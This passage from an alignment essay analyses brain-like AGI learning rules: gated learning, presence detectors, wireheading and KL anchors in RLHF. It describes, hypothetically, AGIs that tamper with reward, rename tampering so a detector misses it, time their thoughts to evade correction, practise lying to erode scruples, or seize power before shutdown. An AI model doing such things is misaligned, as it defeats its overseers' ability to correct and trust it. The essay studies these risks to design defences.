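Gerstner and colleagues mention such models, in which a separate attention signal multiplies the broadcast signal. In a permanent freeze, G stays at 0.

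### Dopamine, noradrenaline and acetylcholine

In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity*, Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2014) measured when dopamine must arrive for a connection in the striatum to grow. They used light to imitate an incoming signal at a single spine, a tiny bump where a neuron receives input, and made the neuron fire immediately after. They repeated this pairing ten times in one second and stimulated dopamine fibres at various moments before, during or after it. The spine grew only if the dopamine came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the signals. The researchers linked this window to an enzyme in the neuron's thin outer branches that became active only when the timing was right.

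Dopamine that came a second before the pairing began had no effect, so a reward does not make a connection ready to learn from whatever happens next. Shindou, Shindou and colleagues tested the same idea in adult mice and reached the conclusion stated in their paper's title, *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning*.

Other connections respond to other signals and stay ready for them for different lengths of time. The table uses experiments that Gerstner and colleagues review, with each delay measured from the end of the paired activity.

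| Brain area | Signal | Effect on the connection | Delay that worked | Delay that was too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striatum | Dopamine | Strengthens | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Visual and prefrontal cortex | Noradrenaline | Strengthens | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Visual and prefrontal cortex | Serotonin | Weakens | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Hippocampus | Dopamine | Strengthens a connection that would otherwise weaken | 1 minute | 30 minutes |

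The experiments on the cortex used slices of brain tissue. *Norepinephrine potentiates and serotonin depresses visual cortical responses by transforming eligibility traces* (Hong, Mesik and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, reports that norepinephrine also raises the visual cortex's responses and serotonin lowers them. A modelling study, *The Role of Multiple Neuromodulators in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), argues that separate signals for strengthening and weakening make learning more flexible and stable. Designers could use separate signals in an AGI and require stronger evidence to weaken an important value than to strengthen one. But if the weakening signal almost never came, every accidental reward would strengthen a value and little would weaken it again.

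Noradrenaline is the clearest example of a signal that does not depend on reward. *Neuromodulation of hippocampal long-term synaptic plasticity* (2019) associates its release with novelty and "unexpected uncertainty". According to the review *Research progress on the role of the locus coeruleus in cognitive function*, moderate levels help keep neural networks stable and flexible, but very high or very low levels impair thinking.

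The role of acetylcholine is less clear. It did not convert traces into lasting changes in the slices of visual cortex, but it does seem to help form memories in the hippocampus. One way it may do so, like noradrenaline, is by making NMDA receptors more active. Acetylcholine may therefore make learning easier without marking when it should happen. This would also fit the earlier finding about Lynx1, which suggests that a developmental brake can act on a signal that varies from moment to moment.

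The three-factor rule does not cover all learning. In the hippocampus, some neurons come to respond to a particular place. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* (2021) notes that experiments on this kind of learning contradict three-factor rules that require both neurons to be active together, and proposes a rule whose trace depends only on the sending neuron. At the connections in the last row of the table, leaving out the dopamine reversed learning instead of preventing it. Designers would therefore have to check what their learning rule does without a signal before treating the signal's absence as a pause.

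### Gates in artificial systems

Programmers can write the same rule into an artificial network. *Meta-SpikePropamine* (2023) applies it to a network whose units communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. At each time step, the network keeps a fixed fraction of the old trace and adds a new contribution from joint activity. With a fraction of 0.9, about half the trace is left after seven steps. The third signal can be a prediction error, or an estimate of how much better an action is than the alternatives.

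These signals regulate one connection at a time. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) makes the more ambitious argument that AI systems should control their own learning. At present, engineers decide when a model learns and from what. The proposed design would combine one system that learns by observing with another that learns by acting, and add a controller called System M. This controller would monitor a few summary signals and use them to connect or disconnect the other systems, or switch them between learning and merely operating. It would not process images or plan movements itself. One of the paper's examples from nature is sleep, when the brain shuts out the senses and blocks movement while much of its learning continues.

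System M would respond to three types of signal: those from the agent's own learning, such as uncertainty or prediction error; those from its body, such as pain or low energy; and events that evolution has prepared an animal to recognise, such as another's direct gaze. Dupoux and colleagues propose keeping the controller's rules fixed during the agent's lifetime, though they concede that this may seem extreme. They offer only a blueprint, and say that AI still has no unified controller of this kind. Parts of one do exist, such as prioritised experience replay, in which a program stores its past experiences and learns more often from those that produced large TD errors.

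Surprise can be a bad reason to change a value, even though it is a sensible reason to learn about the world. In the earlier honesty example, both agents predicted all their early rewards correctly, so a gate that opened only on surprise would have closed for both, regardless of their weights. When the agent with equal weights told its first undetected lie, it earned 1 but had expected 0.5, so the gate would have reopened and allowed the update the designers would want to prevent.

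Fixed rules would not fully protect the gate either, because the agent's own learning produces some of the signals. An agent that understood the controller could keep the gate closed by avoiding surprising situations. Designers might therefore prefer a signal from outside the agent, and Byrnes thinks evolution found one for compassion.

### A detector that learns only in company

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes asks how genes could make a person care about people who are absent. Genes can build simple detectors for faces, voices and some kinds of touch, but these respond only to someone physically present.

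His answer is a learned detector, one of the Thought Assessors, which finds patterns in a person's thoughts that go with the presence of other people. It learns when sensory input matches the innate patterns for "person". At other times its learning rate is zero, but it keeps working, so it can still respond when someone thinks about an absent friend who is suffering. Innate circuits can then produce a real feeling of displeasure.

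Without the gate, a person would gradually stop reacting to friends who are out of sight. Suppose the learned detector responds to the thought of an absent friend with a strength of 1, while the innate detectors give 0 because the friend is not in the room. If the learned detector kept updating towards 0 at a learning rate of 0.1, its response would drop to 0.12 after 20 such thoughts. With the gate closed, the response stays at 1.

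This gate controls a detector that helps produce reward, and the value function keeps learning from that reward. The person can still acquire new desires about absent friends, such as wanting to phone them, while the detector stays the same.

Byrnes illustrates the idea with an imaginary being called Omega, who offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it will put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien so far away that no signal could ever travel between them. In return, Omega will protect 100,000 people from HIV. Byrnes would press the button. The offers get worse each day, and by the tenth, pressing it would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his wife. Byrnes would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out if he accepted.

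Byrnes compares this with an AGI in a laboratory that breaks a minor rule, isn't caught and benefits. Each success strengthens its desire to break rules when nobody will catch it, until it is ready to copy itself onto the internet and gain power. Byrnes also got something he wanted by pressing the button on the first day, so it may seem puzzling that he doesn't change in the same way.

Byrnes's explanation is that the AGI's reward depends only on visible behaviour and its effects, so undetected harm does not lower its reward. The human reward function also depends on what a person is thinking. When Byrnes imagines the dying aliens, he feels bad immediately, much as he would if he stubbed his toe. The aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so his innate detectors would probably not respond to them even if he met them. He cares about them because the learned detector responds to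 the idea of someone suffering, and nothing that happens in their absence weakens that response.

Nobody has tested this hypothesis, and Byrnes calls his account oversimplified. One commenter suspects that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button. The long acceptance of slavery is a more serious problem for using presence as a gate, because people accepted it even when they could see and hear the slaves. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that this is partly because people constantly and half-consciously choose whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and tend to choose whichever feels better. Another person's presence may therefore allow compassion to develop without ensuring that it does.

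### Who counts as present

A designer copying this gate would have to decide what counts as a person being present. The AGI may be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria if the detector is too narrow, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if it is too broad. Byrnes would tune it to people and leave animals out, reasoning that most people want animals treated well and that the AGI would take this into account. He expects ordinary machine learning to detect faces and speech well enough.

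Videos may be suitable for some kinds of learning but not others. Byrnes thinks an AGI could learn sympathy by watching many videos of people who are happy or in pain. To learn to want people's approval, it would need live conversations, because people in videos don't react to the AGI. The designers could also choose whose approval counts, which parents of teenagers cannot do. But Byrnes worries that an AGI trained on one person's approval would just learn to make a good impression on that person.

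How often these signals permit learning may matter too. In a dialogue Byrnes writes between his pessimistic and optimistic sides, the pessimist observes that people can start to behave badly or strangely when they have no social contact, or when they hold unchecked power over others. Human decency may therefore need regular correction from people who can object. The optimist replies that this need might depend on a setting that designers could change in an AGI, and the dialogue does not settle the question. If the pessimist is right, an AGI that worked alone for long periods would need regular contact with people, and its designers could not let it choose when.

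### Why a pause does not produce kindness

Byrnes had used the paused detector to support a general link between pausing updates and kindness, but he withdrew that claim in 2026. In the aliens example, the pause only preserves his reaction. The kindness comes from a reward function that responds to his belief about whether the aliens are happy.

The table separates these two parts of the explanation. It applies Byrnes's reasoning to four imaginary agents.

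| What the agent's reward responds to | Reactions keep updating when people are absent | Reactions stop updating when people are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Getting caught | The agent learns that undetected harm costs it nothing | The agent stays afraid of getting caught, and may wait for a plan that seems certain to work |
| Believing that someone is suffering | Its concern for absent people may fade | Its concern for absent people lasts |

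Only the last agent would reliably refuse Omega's final offer. The agent that fears getting caught might look just as well behaved for years. Byrnes warns that a ruthless AGI with this kind of risk aversion would hold back until it had a very good plan.

A presence gate would not have fixed the honesty example either. The supervisor is present when the agent tells an undetected lie, so the gate would be open and the agent would learn that the lie had been rewarded. Pausing learning this way protects a reaction only from experiences that happen while people are away. To learn honesty from experiences with people, the agent would need a reward that depended on whether it was deceiving them, and nobody knows how to write one.

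### Reactions that confirm themselves

A learned reaction can also stop changing while learning is still switched on. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes how this could happen with fear. The Thought Assessor that predicts the body's alarm reaction can also trigger it. If the thought of a spider leads the Thought Assessor to predict alarm, and the prediction triggers alarm, the prediction comes true. Meeting a harmless spider does not correct the prediction, because the brain has no independent signal that the alarm was a mistake. Byrnes connects this to what the blogger Scott Alexander called "trapped priors" in a 2021 essay. A prior is an expectation held before seeing new evidence, and a trapped prior shapes the experience that ought to correct it.

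The loop is easy to write down. Let p be the predicted alarm, and let s be the share of the actual alarm that comes from the prediction. The rest comes from innate circuits, which give 0 for a harmless spider. The actual alarm is then s × p, and the prediction updates like this:

p ← p + 0.1 × (s × p − p)

If p starts at 1, the outcome after 100 harmless spiders depends on s:

| Share of the alarm that comes from the prediction (s) | Predicted alarm after 100 harmless spiders |
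|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1 |

In the last row the learning rate is still 0.1, but the error is always zero because the prediction produces its own evidence. Designers who checked an AGI's learning rate would see that learning was switched on, and the small errors might convince them that the AGI had learned correctly. A gate that allowed learning only after a surprise would stay closed, however harmful the reaction was.

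Compassion for the aliens lasts for a similar reason: there is never a face or voice to show whether the reaction is appropriate. Designers would want to keep the compassion and remove the phobia, but the mechanism works the same way for both. They would have to examine what each reaction responds to and decide case by case whether to correct it.

Byrnes suggests that correcting a phobia might require carefully designed exposure therapy, in which a person meets the feared thing under controlled conditions. A variation on the spider example shows why the design could matter. Suppose the innate circuits can correct a reaction only while it is weaker than 0.5, and stronger reactions confirm themselves. Suppose also that when one fear falls, each stronger fear falls by half as much.

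| Stage | Fear of a photograph | Fear of a spider in a jar | Fear of a loose spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| After sessions with the photograph | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| After sessions with the jar | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| After sessions with the loose spider | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting with the photograph makes each later step possible. The loose spider would be a useless first step, because a fear of 0.8 keeps confirming itself. An AGI's designers could likewise begin with situations where a mistaken reaction is weak enough for outside evidence to change it.

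The correction might not last. Exposure therapy relies on repeated safe encounters, much like extinction, after which the adult rats often relapsed.

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* suggests that an AGI with long-term goals might also use "some kind of exposure therapy" on itself to weaken its immediate scruples. It might start by telling trivial lies that upset nobody and work up to serious ones. Allowing learning only when people are present would not prevent this, because the AGI could practise on them.

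## Suspending learning while the agent thinks about its own reward

Designers could build a gate that responds to what the agent is thinking about, rather than to what is around it, as a presence gate does. The obvious subject to single out is the agent's own reward, because an agent that understands what produces its reward may come to want the reward itself and lose interest in whatever its designers meant to encourage.

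Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments that sent current through a wire into an animal's brain. In the 1950s, rats that could switch on the current by pressing a lever kept pressing it, even for 24 hours, without stopping to eat, drink or rest, until they collapsed. The AI equivalent might be to overwrite the number in memory that records the reward. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* counts wireheading as a special case of specification gaming.

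Byrnes thinks an AGI could be dangerous before it starts wireheading, even if afterwards, like people on powerful drugs, it would rarely plan anything elaborate. If it thought the plan through, it would realise that people would soon shut it down and repair the fault. It might therefore take control of its surroundings or the power grid first, or build another AI to guard it.

He does not think wireheading is inevitable. Nearly everyone likes feeling good, which he calls a weak wireheading drive, but hardly anyone cares only about that. Designers might hope to keep an AGI's drive equally weak, or to stop it from forming.

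### How the thought of reward becomes attractive

Before an agent can want reward, it must learn that it has a reward signal, and its value function must learn to assign a positive value to the idea of reward. Under Byrnes's simplified rule, whatever thought is active when reward arrives gets credit for it.

Knowing that something would be rewarding does not necessarily make an agent want it. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and although he is sure it would produce intense feelings, imagining it leaves him almost unmoved. People become addicted through using cocaine rather than reading about it. Similarly, an AGI could know exactly how to tamper with its reward and not want to.

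But the thought of reward can gain value during ordinary work. In an invented example, an agent does three kinds of job and earns a reward of 1 for each one it finishes. It understands its own workings, so it also thinks "my reward is going up" each time. Its value function adds a weight for the job and a weight for the thought of reward. All the weights start at zero and learn at the same rate:

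error = 1 − (weight on this job + weight on reward)

Each job's weight changes only when the agent does that job, but the weight on reward changes whenever it does any of the three. The weight on reward therefore grows as fast as the three job weights combined. Learning stops when each job's weight and the weight on reward add up to 1, with 0.25 on each job and 0.75 on reward. With ten kinds of job, the weight on reward would be 0.91.

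The agent with three jobs values a plan to overwrite the reward number at 0.75, because the plan involves no job. A finished job is worth 1, but if the effort of doing it reduces that value by 0.3, it is worth only 0.7. The agent then values overwriting the number more than doing the job, although it has never tried overwriting it.

The order of learning matters. If the agent mastered the three jobs before it knew about its reward, each job's weight would already be 1. There would be no error left to correct, so the thought of reward would gain no weight. Byrnes calls this the "Finders Keepers" property of learning and connects it to what psychologists call blocking. The protection is incomplete because a new job brings new errors. If the agent then learned a fourth job while practising the others, the weight on reward would rise to 0.2. Byrnes also notes that a better predictor can still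 displace an older one, and the best predictor of reward is the number that records it.

Once the agent has successfully tampered with its reward, its value function learns from the result much as an addict's does. By then it may be too late to correct the plan.

Some alignment researchers think wireheading is unlikely in practice because reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and in ordinary training those thoughts have nothing to do with the transistors that store the reward. This argument works for an agent that doesn't know how its training works, but an AGI probably would know. Present AI systems may also show early signs of the problem. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that AIs have shown various signs of "fitness-seeking", a motive closely related to wanting reward.

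### An undeveloped proposal

Byrnes has said that designers need to prevent the update that makes the thought of reward attractive, even though that update would make the value function better at predicting reward. He has only rough ideas about how to do this. Designers could adjust the timing of learning, or limit which concepts can get credit for which rewards, much as rats easily learn to link nausea with a taste but not with a sound. Preventing the drive for reward entirely would probably require finding the concept of reward inside the world-model and disconnecting it from the value function by hand.

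A reader suggested leaving the reward out of the world-model's inputs, but admitted that this would work only until the AGI looked at its own memory.

Suspending learning is a different remedy, because the AGI could still think about its reward and the connection would remain. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes several ways to pause an agent's updates, but none depends on whether the agent is thinking about its reward. Byrnes's main discussion of wireheading doesn't propose suspending learning at those moments either. Somebody may have developed the idea elsewhere, but a designer starting from these posts would have to work out the steps.

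### Recognising the thought

Suspending learning while the agent thinks about its own reward requires a way to detect those thoughts. In Byrnes's design, Thought Assessors already translate the agent's thoughts into a few simple signals, and he notes that designers could add more assessors purely for monitoring. One of these could learn to detect whether a thought concerns the agent's own reward.

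To train a detector for the AGI's thoughts about its own reward, the designers would need labelled examples. They could show the AGI texts and videos about reward and record which parts of its world-model became active. But this might produce a detector for reward in general, which would react whenever the AGI read a textbook on reinforcement learning or discussed a colleague's salary. Byrnes had a similar difficulty when he considered teaching an AGI not to manipulate people. Watching a video of Alice manipulating Bob would not teach the AGI the concept "I am manipulating Bob", and in 2021 he did not know how to bridge that gap.

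An alternative to suspending learning is to prevent the AGI from thinking about its reward at all. Byrnes would like a way to keep an AGI from thinking about a chosen subject, but he has no reliable one. He also worries that an AGI without self-awareness couldn't monitor and improve its own thinking, which it would need to do for difficult work.

The detector has to finish its check before the value function changes. Byrnes imagines walking down the street, thinking about a television programme, when someone punches him in the back. His attention has to move to the punch before his brain assigns the blame, or he will learn to expect back pain whenever he thinks about the programme. An AGI's software could briefly delay each update until the detector has checked the thought that would get the credit.

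### One missed thought a day

Suppose, for illustration, that an AGI has 100,000 thoughts a day and 100 of them concern its reward. A detector that catches 99% of those thoughts misses one a day. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, it suspends learning for 999 ordinary thoughts, so about nine in ten suspensions are mistakes.

Suppose also that each missed thought coincides with a reward of 1, that the learning rate is 0.01, and that the thought starts with a value of 0. After n misses its value is

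V = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Share of reward thoughts caught | Missed in a year | Value after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36,500 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 365 | 0.97 |
| 99.9% | About 37 | 0.31 |
| 99.99% | About 4 | 0.04 |

Without a detector, the value would reach 0.97 in less than four days. A detector that catches 99% of the thoughts delays this to a year but doesn't prevent it, because freezing learning preserves the small gain from each missed thought, and the next miss adds to it.

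The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because many thoughts about reward would coincide with no reward, and the value would fall each time the detector missed one of those. It is optimistic in another respect. If the AGI overwrote its reward with 1,000 and the detector missed it, that single update would raise the value from 0 to 10. The designers would therefore need to cap the size of the reward, and the AGI would have to be unable to change the cap.

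The result depends heavily on whether the designers freeze learning or set the reward to zero during flagged thoughts. If they set the reward to zero and leave learning on, the 99 thoughts caught each day lower the value, and the one missed thought never raises it above 0.02.

Some people treat addiction in a similar way. Naltrexone reduces the reward from opioids, and Byrnes says that a person who takes it is editing their own reward function.

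Setting the reward to zero also damages ordinary values when the detector makes mistakes. The next table compares the two methods, again with a learning rate of 0.01.

| What the detector does | Value with a freeze | Value with reward at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Misses one thought about reward a day for a year | 0.97 | Below 0.02 |
| Wrongly flags 1% of thoughts about a job worth 1 | 1.00 | About 0.99 |
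| Wrongly flags half of thoughts about a job worth 1 | 1.00 | About 0.50 |

Random mistakes in detecting thoughts about reward do little harm whether the method freezes learning or sets the reward to zero, but consistent mistakes could be serious if the reward is set to zero. For example, thoughts about whether a supervisor will be satisfied may look very similar to thoughts about reward. If the AGI repeatedly got zero reward for them by mistake, it could gradually lose its wish to satisfy the supervisor, whereas a freeze would only slow its learning.

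Even with a reward of zero, the thought of tampering could still gain value from whatever followed it, as the corridor did by leading to the lever. If the AGI then thought about something it already liked, such as avoiding a dull job, learning would carry some of that value back to the thought of tampering. To prevent this, the designers would also have to exclude the next thought's value from the update.

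### When learning can resume

Learning should sometimes stay off for a while after the thought ends. If the AGI used eligibility traces with a time constant of one second, a reward arriving one second after the thought would still strengthen it, even though learning was suspended during the thought. The trace would take 4.6 seconds to fall to 1% of its starting value.

With 1,098 alarms a day, waiting that long after each one could make the AGI miss almost 7% of its value learning. At 100,000 thoughts a day, each thought lasts less than a second, so each wait would cover about five more thoughts. Programmers could instead clear the flagged thought's traces in software, which would interrupt less learning.

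Clearing the traces would not help with rewards that arrive much later. In the brain, some neurons involved in taste stay ready to learn for hours, which is how nausea can put someone off a meal they ate earlier. An AGI that learned over long delays would need a record of which thoughts the gate had excluded.

### Judging a plan by present goals

Theorists have studied reward tampering in simpler, idealised agents. One of their remedies concerns how an agent judges its plans. It can ask what its reward will be after the plan, or it can imagine the resulting world and judge that by its present goals. The difference is easy to see if the goal is to finish a job and the alternative is to overwrite the reward:

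| Plan | Score by future reward | Score by present goals |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the job | 1 | 1 |
| Overwrite the reward with 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Theorists have found that an idealised agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless only if the agent foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the resulting future by its present goals. If it failed to foresee the effects, it might accept a change that made it abandon its work. If it judged the future by its future goals instead, it could do best by adopting a goal that was easy to achieve.

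Byrnes's brain-like AGI comes close to the second condition, because it judges plans by its current value function. He compares it to someone who loves the moon and learns that a supervillain plans to blow it up. That person would not solve the problem by convincing himself that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling. A commenter replied that people do this sort of thing all the time; some bodybuilders, for example, inject synthol to make their muscles look bigger. Byrnes thinks such a person may simply want enormous arms. In either case, an agent's current goals protect only what its concepts refer to, which may not be what the designers intended.

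The larger problem for a brain-like AGI is that its goals keep changing as its value function learns from reward. Byrnes warns that if the value function ever matched the reward function perfectly, the AGI would want to wirehead. Suspending learning while the AGI thinks about its own reward would be one way to prevent a perfect match.

A related design treats reward as evidence about what the designers want, not as the goal. The agent may take only actions whose expected reward agrees with its beliefs about what the designers want, so they don't have to list every action that counts as tampering. They could use a similar comparison as a second detector, and suspend learning when the reward was much higher than the work seemed to deserve. This would catch a reward of 1,000, but it might miss an AGI that gave itself an ordinary reward for a job it had only pretended to do.

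Some researchers reject this approach because they do not expect trained agents to maximise reward. They would rather study which sequences of rewards produce the values designers want. For a brain-like AGI, both the sequence of rewards and the risk of reward-seeking matter, because rewards shape its values and it may later want to control those rewards.

### Feedback on a different action

Another remedy separates the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. In an invented example, accurate feedback is 0.8 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering makes the feedback system give every action a 1. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, tampering scores higher than working.

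Now suppose the agent chooses what to do by tossing a coin, and tosses again to decide which action to ask about.

| Action it asks about | Feedback while it works | Feedback while it tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Tampering | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Tampering now turns both answers into 1, so it gives neither action an advantage. The agent learns from the honest answers to prefer working.

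This method fails if the tampering depends on the question. An AGI could make the system answer 1 when asked about tampering and 0 when asked about working, so the averages would be 0.5 for tampering and 0.4 for working. The method also requires supervisors to judge actions the agent has not carried out. They could do this for important decisions, but not for each of 100,000 thoughts a day.

### Interruptions that do not distort learning

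Suspending learning is a kind of interruption. Researchers have studied the similar problem of how operators can stop an agent without teaching it to avoid being stopped. Whether this is possible depends on the agent's update rule.

In a simple example, an agent can get a reward of 1 in a workshop or 0.6 at a desk. For safety, the operators interrupt half of its workshop visits and send it away with no reward. A learning rule based on what actually happens next, such as Sarsa, gives the workshop a value of 0.5, so the agent chooses the desk and learns to avoid interruption. Q-learning instead bases the workshop's value on the best action available there, even if the operators prevented that action. The workshop's value is then 1, and the agent keeps going there.

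Interruptions therefore leave learning unbiased if the learning rule does not treat an action forced by the operators as the agent's own choice. The agent must also get enough uninterrupted attempts at each action to learn its value. If the operators stopped every visit to the workshop, even Q-learning could not discover that the reward there is 1.

A gate on learning has to meet a similar condition. Let G again be 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one. If an activity leads directly to a reward r and nothing follows it, its value settles at

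V = average of (G × r) ÷ average of G

The learned value equals the true average reward only if the gate's closing is uncorrelated with the reward. Suppose an activity succeeds half the time, earning 1, and fails half the time, earning 0. If the gate blocks half of all updates at random, the value still settles at 0.5, only more slowly. If it blocks half of the updates from failures and none from successes, the value settles at 0.67. If it blocks every update from failures, the agent will value the activity as though it always succeeded.

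### The agent's own thoughts would operate the gate

An agent could easily produce that bias unintentionally. People often think about a reward when they have just failed to get it, and an AGI might do the same. It would then learn from its successes but not from many of its failures.

The AGI could also avoid correction deliberately. Byrnes thinks people have some indirect control over how their brains assign credit, but no direct control, just as he cannot cry at will but can bring on a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in cold rain. An AGI that expected a correction could think about its reward until the correction had passed, and so keep the habit its operators were trying to change.

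Setting the reward to zero would make this worse. If a correction normally counted as −1, the AGI could raise it to 0 by thinking about reward at the right moment, and because learning would still be on, it could learn to do so. The designers could set only positive rewards to zero, but then whenever the system wrongly detected that the AGI was thinking about reward, it would remove any praise and leave criticism in place.

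An agent could also avoid the gate by thinking about tampering in terms the detector does not recognise, such as "routine maintenance" of a certain memory location. This does not require deliberate deception either, because thoughts that the detector misses can gain value, and the agent will tend to return to thoughts it values. Misses would therefore become more frequent than one a day. If they became ten times as common, the value would reach 0.97 in about 37 days instead of a year.

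One response is to remove the agent's interest in the gate. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) adapts an earlier idea of Armstrong's to create agents that are indifferent to changes in their values, so they would neither resist nor encourage such updates. This indifference covers only the update situations that the designers have programmed the agent to accept. It might discourage deliberate manipulation of the gate, but it would not prevent the accidental bias that comes from thinking about reward after a failure.

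### Lessons the agent would miss

Suspending learning would also prevent the AGI from learning that tampering with its reward is wrong. If operators caught it doing this, they would want to give it a negative reward. But the AGI would almost certainly be thinking about its reward at that moment, so its learning would be suspended and it would not learn from the negative reward.

The loss may be smaller than it seems, because a negative reward after being caught could teach the AGI to tamper more carefully, just as the agent in the honesty example learned to value not being caught. Suspending learning would at least avoid teaching that, but it would also preserve any wish to tamper that the AGI had acquired before the gate came into use.

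A one-way gate might help by blocking updates that make thoughts about reward more attractive and allowing those that make them less attractive. But some of these thoughts are useful. An AGI that notices a flaw in its reward function should report it, which it can't do without thinking about its reward. The gate would stop the AGI from learning from praise for such a report but let it learn from a supervisor's annoyance, so it could learn to keep quiet about the flaws its designers most need to know about.

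Operators could reopen the gate by hand for particular lessons, such as rewarding an honest report. They would then be choosing the updates themselves, and only for events they knew about. They could also teach some lessons through staged attempts at tampering before switching the gate on. The AGI would have to understand its reward well enough to follow the lesson, but not yet be able to tamper with its real reward.

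If some learning got past the gate anyway, the designers might find that their AGI wanted a high score for its own sake. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider giving an AI what it wants in such cases, because a high score takes almost no resources to provide. They can award the score without changing the AI's parameters, which means delivering reward with learning switched off. The post limits this to AIs that nobody has caught behaving dangerously, and to cases where it wouldn't make the AI much less useful or risk giving it more ambitious bad goals. An AGI that wanted its high score to last would be harder to satisfy, because it would still have a reason to make sure that nobody could ever take the score away.

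## Anchoring values softly instead of freezing them

A gate blocks some updates completely, while an anchor only makes values harder to change, so strong evidence that a value is wrong can still change it. Engineers already use anchors when they train neural networks, so results exist for current systems, though not for a brain-like AGI.

Parisi, Kemker and colleagues (2018), in *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks*, describe the underlying problem as the stability–plasticity dilemma. A system has to be plastic enough to absorb new information, but stable enough that new learning does not wipe out the old. Freezing the value function gives up all its plasticity, whereas anchoring it is a compromise between stability and plasticity.

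### Staying close to a reference policy

The best-known anchor comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they also penalise the language model for moving away from a reference policy. A policy gives the probability of each action or answer a system could choose. The reference policy is usually the language model as it was before this stage of training.

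The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = sum over all answers of π × ln(π ÷ π_ref)

Here π is the new policy's probability of giving an answer, and π_ref is the reference policy's. If the two policies are identical, KL is 0. Training maximises the average reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the anchor.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, derive the form of the best policy under such a penalty. It multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by an exponential function of the reward r, and then rescales them to add up to 1:

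π is proportional to π_ref × exp(r ÷ β)

Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit once in every thousand answers, and the exploit earns one more unit of reward than any ordinary answer.

| β | Factor by which the exploit gains on ordinary answers | How often the trained policy uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

As β falls, the policy shifts to the exploit quite suddenly, using it in half of all answers at a β of about 0.145. To choose β safely, the designers would have to know how much extra reward the exploit earned. If it earned two extra units, the policy would already use it 96% of the time at β = 0.2.

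The formula also doesn't depend on whether an answer is good. The same table would apply to a rare but admirable answer that earned one extra unit, so an anchor strong enough to hold back the exploit would also hold back that answer.

### How far a policy can move before it gets worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

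The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. One of their methods, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of KL, and a and b are constants fitted to the data, the true score under best-of-n was close to

score = d × (a − b × d)

This is highest at d = a ÷ 2b and returns to its starting level at d = a ÷ b. So a policy at four times the best KL has lost everything it gained. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it at n = 60,000.

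Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the true score at any given KL divergence from the starting policy. Training settled earlier, which they compare to early stopping, though they warn that the result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a KL anchor, like a single global stop, helps only when an agent learns the intended behaviour before the exploit. For honesty, Byrnes expects the agent to learn the exploit first.

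Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It still has a reference policy and a coefficient, β, that sets the penalty for moving away from it, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that DPO and similar methods also overoptimise, and that the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning describes this well.

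The safe distance also depends on how much feedback the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of KL or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

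Leaving constants aside, the logarithm is 6.9 for a thousand comparisons and 13.8 for a million. A thousand times as much feedback would therefore only double the KL that the designers could usefully allow, and would raise the achievable improvement by about 41%. Even the smaller allowance would let a policy use the one-in-a-thousand exploit every time, because that policy's KL would be ln(1,000), which is also 6.9.

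### When a huge error costs almost nothing

KL divergence depends on how much the probabilities change, not on how much reward is at stake. If an exploit yields enough reward, a policy can increase its total reward while using the exploit very rarely.

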